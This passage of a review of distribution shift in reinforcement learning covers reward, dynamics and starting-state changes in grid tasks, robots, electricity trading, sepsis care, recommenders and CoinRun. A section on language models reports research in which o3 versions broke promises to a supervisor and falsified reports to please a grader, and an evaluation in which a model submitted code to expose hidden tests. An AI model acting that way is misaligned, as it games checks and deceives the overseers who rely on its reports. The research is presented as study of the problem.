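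### Changes while the agent is still learning

The policies in these tests were frozen, so they could not learn from the new conditions. Wibowo and colleagues instead trained their agents for 250 episodes, changed one of the five factors in their decomposition, and then continued training for another 150 episodes. In their task, an agent moves around a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles and one target, and sees only nearby cells.

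| Factor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The agent starts at the bottom of the grid | It starts on the right |
| Observation | The agent sees the cells around it correctly | The view is shifted by one cell in each direction |
| Policy implementation | The agent uses its exact action scores | It uses rounded scores |
| Transitions | The obstacles stay still | They move one cell at every step |
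| Reward | −0.0001 per move, −10 for an obstacle, +10 for the target | −0.1, −1 and +1 |

They compared PPO with two other standard algorithms, deep Q-network (DQN) and advantage actor-critic (A2C), running each five times. DQN estimates the value of each action from stored past experience. A2C, like PPO, adjusts its policy using recent experience. Just before the change, DQN succeeded in about 96% of episodes, A2C in 81% and PPO in 73%.

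In the next table, the first number in each cell is the average success rate after the change, and the second is the success rate over the last 50 episodes.

| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 55%, 48% | 72%, 81% | 59%, 62% |
| Observation | 44%, 61% | 56%, 65% | 76%, 90% |
| Policy implementation | 87%, 77% | 82%, 78% | 81%, 83% |
| Transitions | 80%, 91% | 59%, 44% | 46%, 40% |
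| Reward | 75%, 68% | 63%, 61% | 68%, 62% |

By the end, DQN had largely adapted to the moving obstacles, but it still failed in about a third of episodes under the new rewards. For A2C and PPO, the moving obstacles did more harm than the new rewards. The shifted view hurt DQN most of all, while PPO finished at 90%. DQN would have looked the most adaptable of the three in an experiment that changed only the transitions, and the least adaptable in one that changed only the observations.

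These comparisons are rough because results varied widely between runs, and Wibowo and colleagues note that several differences between the algorithms are small relative to that variation. PPO was also still improving when the change came, so its success rate could rise even while the change slowed its progress. All three algorithms did worse after every change than in runs without one. For DQN, the averages over all 400 episodes imply that it would have succeeded in about 99% of the later episodes if nothing had changed.

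The first number in each cell also understates the damage, because success at any point is averaged over the preceding 50 episodes, and episodes from before the change get about a sixth of the weight. The second number doesn't have this problem.

The same averaging makes it hard to tell how the agents performed before they adapted. Wibowo and colleagues measure the immediate effect as the difference between the last success rate before the change and the first one after it. These two averages share 49 of their 50 episodes, so they can differ by at most 2 percentage points. For DQN with a new starting state, the drop was exactly 2 points, so a failure replaced a success in all five runs. Because the measure includes only one episode per run after the change, the experiment provides much better evidence about relearning than about how a fixed policy would perform.

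### What the reward changes measure

In the three benchmarks, "reward shift" or a similar term means a change to the learning signal, not to the reward function that engineers use to judge the policy.

In Gu and colleagues' definitions, the agent learns from a disturbed reward, but the objective is still the sum of the true rewards. (They also allow the true reward function to change, but it doesn't change in their reward-noise experiment.) If a warehouse owner pays the right amount on average but makes random errors in the accounts, the robot has a harder time learning which actions are rewarded, although the owner still wants the same thing.

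Chen and colleagues also disturb the reward only during training and test on the original task. In one set of experiments they corrupt the rewards in Hopper, and in another they withhold the rewards and give the accumulated total every 4 to 64 steps. The delay leaves the total unchanged but makes it harder to work out which actions produced it.

Corrupting the training reward can be equivalent to changing the objective after training if it changes the average reward for some actions relative to others, because the agent learns from one reward and then faces another. Two of the three corruptions that Chen and colleagues test, Gaussian and uniform noise, don't do this because they average out to zero. The third appears to add a constant to every reward. Hopper's episodes end when it falls, so a constant bonus adds to the reward for staying upright. Doing well on the original task already requires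 staying upright, so this is at most a mild change of objective.

The reward change in the grid is more than a change of scale, because the penalty for a move rises a thousandfold while the other two amounts fall to a tenth. A trip of 20 moves to the target used to earn about 10 and now earns about −1. But for an agent that knew the map, the best route would still be the shortest clear one. Reaching the target earlier is better under both reward functions, and bumping into an obstacle never saves time, because the agent stays where it was. The agent is also still scored on whether it reaches the target.

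The fall in success therefore measures how much the new rewards disrupted learning. The change made all the agent's learned values wrong, although the best route stayed the same. DQN's replay buffer may also have contained old rewards for some time afterwards. The result matters to engineers whose agents keep learning after deployment, but it can't show how a policy that has stopped learning would perform if its owner wanted something else.

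### A new objective for a finished policy

Researchers could test the fixed-reward assumption directly by training one policy to withstand changes in the dynamics and another in the ordinary way, freezing both, and scoring them with a new reward function. None of these three studies includes that comparison. Gadot and colleagues did test trained policies on a new objective by moving the zone the agent had to avoid, but the robust method they tested was designed for changes in reward, not dynamics.

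Moving the goal in the standard version of Pusher creates a new starting state but leaves the reward function unchanged, because the agent observes the goal's position and its reward depends on how far the object is from the goal. Wibowo and colleagues classify moved targets in other studies the same way. A policy trained with the goal always in one place might still fail, because it could do well in training without using that observation. In any case, the combined test included only ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL, both designed for disturbed observations.

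Another test by Chen and colleagues comes closer. They trained policies to open a drawer with a robot arm and tested them under 14 changes, including different friction, a heavier cabinet and longer delays. They scored each policy on whether it opened the drawer and whether it kept a cost based on the arm's joint limits within a budget. DR-PPO, which randomizes the dynamics during training but does not limit the cost, opened the drawer 99.6% of the time and exceeded the budget in every episode. SPiDR-PPO, which randomizes the dynamics and also limits the cost, opened the drawer just as often and stayed within the budget in 84% of episodes.

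A policy can therefore perform very well under changed dynamics and still fail completely on a criterion it was not trained on. This test shows the benefit of including the cost in training. It was not designed to show whether training for changed dynamics makes a policy better or worse than an ordinary one when the criterion changes.

Chen and colleagues say they apply reward shifts during training because these shifts can't alter the actions of a frozen policy. But a new reward function does change the policy's score. If the agent doesn't observe its rewards, a frozen policy behaves the same way under any reward function, so researchers could make the missing comparison by rescoring recorded episodes, without any new training or simulation.

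Suppose an ordinary HalfCheetah policy receives a reward of 6,000 for speed and loses 400 to the penalty for effort, while a robust policy receives 5,000 and loses 100. The ordinary policy has the higher return, 5,600 compared with 4,900. If the effort penalty were five times as large, the robust policy would have the higher return, 4,500 compared with 4,000. Researchers who had recorded the speed reward and effort penalty separately could calculate that the ranking changes when the penalty is about 3.3 times as large.

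The result would depend on which new rewards the researchers tried. In the warehouse, the robust policy of driving slowly does slightly better than the ordinary one when the floor is dry and the owner penalises damage. If the owner instead doubled the speed bonus from 0.3 to 0.6, the robust policy would still earn 0.7, while the ordinary one would earn 1.265. An average over arbitrary reward changes would be of little use, so researchers would need to choose reward changes that happen in real deployments.

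## Applied systems in which the objective or the inputs changed

The fixed-reward assumption fits humanoid robots well, because their main problem at deployment has been a change in dynamics. It fits less well in electricity trading, hospital care, online recommendation and the training of language models. In some of these the objective or the inputs changed, and in others whether the assumption holds depends on what the designer counts as part of the state.

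### Robots whose motors differ from the simulator's

An engineer who trains a humanoid robot in a simulator to copy a recorded jump wants the same jump from the real robot, so the reward stays the same, but the real motors often behave differently from the simulated ones. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025), a study of legged robots, explains that simulators often model electrical and mechanical losses in the motors badly, which makes the real robots inefficient.

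*ASAP* (2025) learns a correction to the robot's commands that makes the simulator's movements match the real ones, then improves the policy in the corrected simulator. On a Unitree G1 humanoid, this cut the error in following the target motion by up to 52.7%. The correction changes only the simulator's dynamics, so in the best case about half of the error came from mismatched dynamics.

*Contact-UAN* (2026) also keeps the simulator's physics and corrects only the motor commands. A correction learned from 6.5 minutes of real walking improved several other behaviours in which the size and timing of forces matter. This suggests that the correction captured something about the motors and not just about walking, as it should if the dynamics can be separated from the task.

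Even for robots, the gap between training and deployment includes more than changed transitions. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) lists errors in sensing alongside errors in the motors, the body and the ground.

### Electricity prices that enter the reward

In *State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klicks, Vržina and François-Lavet (2026) trained agents to trade electricity with a simulated reservoir. Each hour, the agent pumps water up, releases it through a turbine or does nothing. If p is the price and ΔE the energy moved, releasing water earns 0.9pΔE and pumping costs pΔE/0.8. The agent gets back 72% of the energy it buys, so electricity bought at €50 has to sell for more than about €69 to make a profit.

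The agents trained on Belgian electricity prices from 2007 to 2009. Klicks and colleagues picked the best version of each agent using prices from 2010 and 2011, then tested it on prices from 2012 to 2025. The average price rose from about €51 per megawatt-hour in training to €70 in the test period, and the standard deviation rose from €40 to €72. The lowest price fell from €0.01 to −€500, and the agent is paid to pump when the price is negative.

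The agents differed only in their inputs. The table gives each agent's profit as a percentage of what a trader with perfect knowledge of future prices would earn. The simple rule buys when the price is low compared with the previous 34 hours and sells when it is high.

| Inputs, besides the water level | 2010–2011 | 2012–2025 | Median of 39 other European market zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and calendar | 78.9% | 28.8% | 5.7% |
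| Price and calendar relative to recent prices | 26.7% | 10.3% | 1.3% |
| Both, plus a price forecast | 85.3% | 55.6% | 47.5% |
| Simple rule | 49.7% | 37.4% | 29.2% |

Whether this is a reward shift depends on whether the state includes the price. If it does, r(s,a) is the same in every year, because releasing a given amount of water at €60 always earns the same revenue. The agent's trades don't affect the price in this simulation, so the only change is in how prices follow one another, which is a dynamics shift, as with the put option.

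An agent that sees only relative prices is in a different position. A price of €60 after a day between €40 and €60 can look the same to it as a price of €300 after a day between €200 and €300. At full flow, an hour's release earns about €79 in the first case and €397 in the second. For this agent, the average reward for the same inputs and action changes with the market. (It did badly even in 2010–2011, so the shift can't explain most of its low score.)

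A robust method also might not cover the change, even if we call it a dynamics shift. Prices were never negative in training, so no KL or χ² set around the training kernel includes a kernel that produces negative prices, whatever the set's radius. Klicks and colleagues didn't test a robust algorithm, but they recovered much of the loss by giving the agent better inputs.

The fall from 78.9% to 28.8% may overstate the effect of the shift. The simple rule also scored lower in the later period, although Klicks and colleagues had tuned only its window and two thresholds to the training prices. This suggests that the later market was harder to trade in. Comparing each agent with one trained on the later prices would isolate the effect better. *An application of reinforcement learning to residential energy storage under real-time pricing* (2021) made this kind of comparison for a home battery,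 training one agent on each year from 2015 to 2019. When tested on a different year, an agent typically achieved about 94% of the performance of the agent trained on that year. The remaining 6% may be partly due to overfitting, since each year's own agent was tested on the same prices it was trained on.

A test can also hide a price shift. *Reinforcement Learning for Bidding Strategy Optimization in Day-Ahead Energy Market* (2024) drew both its training and its test data from the whole period from 2017 to 2020, so it didn't test the agent on a later market. *Counter-Dyna* (2026), a paper on heating control, added Belgian prices from 2024 to a benchmark that had used prices from 2019. It attributes the price change to the energy crisis and the growing share of renewables.

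### A treatment rule in other hospitals

Patients in septic shock have dangerously low blood pressure, which doctors usually treat first with norepinephrine. It is unclear when to add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to derive a rule for when to start vasopressin from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They evaluated the rule on 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the US.

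The reward function stayed the same. It combined death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, organ function and other measures, with weights the researchers had set in advance. But the patients and the doctors were different. For example, 19% of the original group were on a ventilator when shock began, compared with 57% at a group of 18 hospitals in Pennsylvania. Doctors in Pennsylvania also started vasopressin at a much higher dose of norepinephrine (0.6 µg/kg/min, against 0.14 in California).

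In a decision process, the mix of patients is part of the distribution of starting states. The doctors' use of vasopressin is the policy that the new rule would replace, and the rest of their care is part of the transitions. The study doesn't measure these changes separately.

The study also found no sign that the rule worked less well at the external hospitals. Under the rule, 87% of patients there would have received vasopressin, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. Patients whose treatment matched the rule had 19% lower adjusted odds of dying (95% interval 9% to 27%), and the finding was consistent across the external datasets.

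But the doctors treating these patients weren't following the rule. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared patients whose doctors happened to agree with it to patients whose doctors didn't, and the two groups may have differed in ways the records don't capture. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, advises caution because the benefit is larger than earlier evidence suggests. Randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs put the relative risk of death at 0.95, with an interval that includes no effect. A trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, compares starting vasopressin when the dose of the other drugs is lower with starting it when the dose is higher. It will provide better evidence about timing, but it doesn't test the learned rule.

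Patient records can be very weak evidence about a new policy that differs greatly from what doctors did. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* reports that its evaluation was based on the equivalent of 3 patients out of 2,531 in the original hospital data, and 8 out of 274 in the external data. With so few patients, an engineer couldn't tell whether the policy had transferred, let alone which part of the process had changed.

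A model can fail when it is moved to a different hospital. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* tested a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on an American database, on data from Amsterdam. Its discrimination score there, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.489, and retraining on local data raised it to 0.974. This model only makes predictions, but a treatment policy that relied on it before retraining would have been acting on predictions no better than chance.

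### Recommendations during a sale

In *COTTI*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied recommendations on Fliggy, a Chinese travel site where promotions change who visits, what they buy and when. A user who normally books economy flights may buy a premium hotel package in a sale. Their system learns to predict purchases from labelled examples and doesn't use reinforcement learning, but a recommender trained by reinforcement learning would face the same change.

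Suppose the site counts a booking as a reward of 1, and a promotion raises the chance that a particular user books a particular hotel from 2% to 5%. The rule for counting bookings hasn't changed, but r(s,a), the average reward for showing that user that hotel, has risen from 0.02 to 0.05. If the designer adds the promotion calendar to the state, r(s,a) is again a fixed function, but the agent can learn it only if its training data include similar promotions.

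Huang and colleagues use the calendar to raise predicted purchase rates around the peak of a sale. In training, they also give less weight to sale-time examples that are far from the user's past interests. In a ten-day online experiment, their system had a 3.14% higher conversion rate than the model then in use. The older model also adapted to promotions using data from past ones, so this difference does not measure the conversions lost by ignoring a promotion.

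The adaptation improved overall prediction but made the system worse at finding the items that users went on to buy in categories new to them. Under Huang and colleagues' weighting, an example can count 20 times as much as another that is two standard deviations further from the user's history. A system that treats unusual behaviour as noise will tend to miss users whose preferences have really changed.

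Some recommenders use reinforcement learning with rewards that come partly from another model. *AIGQ* (Xu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to suggest searches on the shopping site Taobao, and part of its reward comes from a model that predicts clicks. If users' tastes change but the click model isn't updated, the agent will keep learning to make suggestions that suit their old tastes.

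A higher predicted reward may also fail to increase user engagement. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a two-week live test of a recommender whose training had improved some of its reward-model scores. The main engagement measures did not change significantly.

### A grader in training, users in deployment

Language models trained by reinforcement learning have this problem in a stronger form. During training, a grader scores each answer. The grader may be a model trained to predict human preferences, or a program that tests code the language model has written. In deployment, people judge an answer by whether it serves the user's purpose, so the reward differs from the training reward even if the questions are exactly the same.

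Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2022 that a language model's score from a learned reward model keeps rising as it is optimized harder against that reward model. Its true quality, as measured by a separate reference model, first rises and then falls.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a trained model pursues what the grader rewards or what its developers want. They studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Behaviour alone usually can't settle the question, because both kinds of model act alike whenever the grader and the developers agree. To make the two disagree, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned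 a second copy on documents with the roles reversed.

Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
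| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern. The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before seeing any of the documents. So the documents about an honest grader made it much more honest, but those about a ruthless grader didn't make it less honest.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two.

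These results are good evidence that training can produce a model that follows the grader. They don't measure how much users lose, because the versions were never released in that form and the conflict was artificial. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by the independent evaluator METR. The model submitted code designed to reveal a task's hidden tests, and its detected cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for any public model in that set-up.

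Widening the set of transition kernels prepares the model for users who reply differently or tools that fail, but the model would still optimize the grader's score in each case.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal when the reward rule and the physics stay the same. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles and earns a fixed reward only for collecting a coin at the far right.

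*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and then played levels with the coin in a random place. They often ran past the coin to the end of the level, a failure called goal misgeneralization. Heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand wall had earned the same reward in training, so the agents had no reason to prefer one to the other.

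The agent now starts in levels with the coin somewhere other than the far right, which had zero probability in training. In the five-factor decomposition of Wibowo and colleagues, that is a change in the distribution of starting states. The reward has not changed, because the coin is worth 10 wherever it is. The transitions have not changed in any state that the agent met in training. If the coin is at the far right, every move has the same result as before.

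A robust agent trained against worse transitions would probably make the same mistake. Even if jumps failed or enemies moved faster during training, running to the right would still find the coin. A designer could treat level creation as an extra first transition, which would make the new coin positions a change in the kernel. But the old and new positions hardly overlap, so the TV distance would be close to 1, and KL sets would exclude the new positions entirely. Even with a TV set large enough to include them, the agent would need to know what to do in levels it had never played.

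Varying the coin's position during training works much better. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find them wherever they were placed.

In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, compared with 56% for a baseline agent. The standard agent didn't seek out the coin but mostly picked up coins that happened to be in its way, so the score alone can make the failure look like partial success.

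Højmark and colleagues doubt that varying the training tasks would be enough for language models. An agent that runs to the right loses reward when the coin is moved. But a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward scores highly on every graded task, however varied the tasks are, so training does not penalize it.

### Working out which part changed

Engineers usually notice a shift because performance has dropped, but a drop alone doesn't identify the cause. In the warehouse, driving fast earned 0.965 per trip on the dry floor and 0.58 on the sealed one. It would also earn 0.58 on the dry floor if the owner cut the payment for an upright box from 0.7 to about 0.295. The robot should slow down on the sealed floor, where driving slowly earns 0.665, but keep driving fast after the payment cut, when driving slowly earns only 0.295.

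The engineers can tell a change in transitions from a change in reward if they record arrivals and payments separately. The share of boxes that arrive upright falls from 95% to 40% when the transitions change and stays the same when only the reward changes. Telling them apart is harder if the sensors may also have changed, because the robot's own records are then unreliable. It is harder still in a hospital, where the reward may depend on whether a patient dies weeks later, and the patients, staff and equipment all differ.

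A successful fix doesn't show what changed, either. Klicks and colleagues roughly doubled their agent's test score by adding inputs, although the change had been in the prices. The Amsterdam study concludes that the part of the model that reads patterns over time needs adapting to each hospital, because retraining that part raised the score to 0.973. But retraining only the final layers raised it from 0.489 to 0.926, so most of the gain was possible without adapting that part.

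Corrections to a simulator can go wrong in a similar way. *Contact-UAN* warns that if a replayed movement starts with the simulated robot's feet in the wrong contact with the ground, the learned correction may compensate for that error instead of for the motors. *Towards bridging the gap* reports that teams often respond to a poor match between simulator and robot by repeatedly adjusting the training reward. The project's history would then show a long list of reward changes, although the fault was in the motors.

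Zheng and Zhao (2025) find in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* that live experiments often underestimate how well a new recommender would do if it served all users. During the experiment, the old recommender still serves most users, so the new one learns from data shaped mostly by the old one. Such experiments may therefore underestimate the gain from adapting to a shift in preferences.

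We also can't use these cases to estimate how often rewards change compared with transitions, because they aren't a fair sample of deployments. Researchers are more likely to write up a failure if they have a method that fixes it, and a figure such as "up to 52.7%" is the best of several results. Some fields also have few deployments. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong, who found that only 11% of the studies of reinforcement learning for building control had reached a real building.
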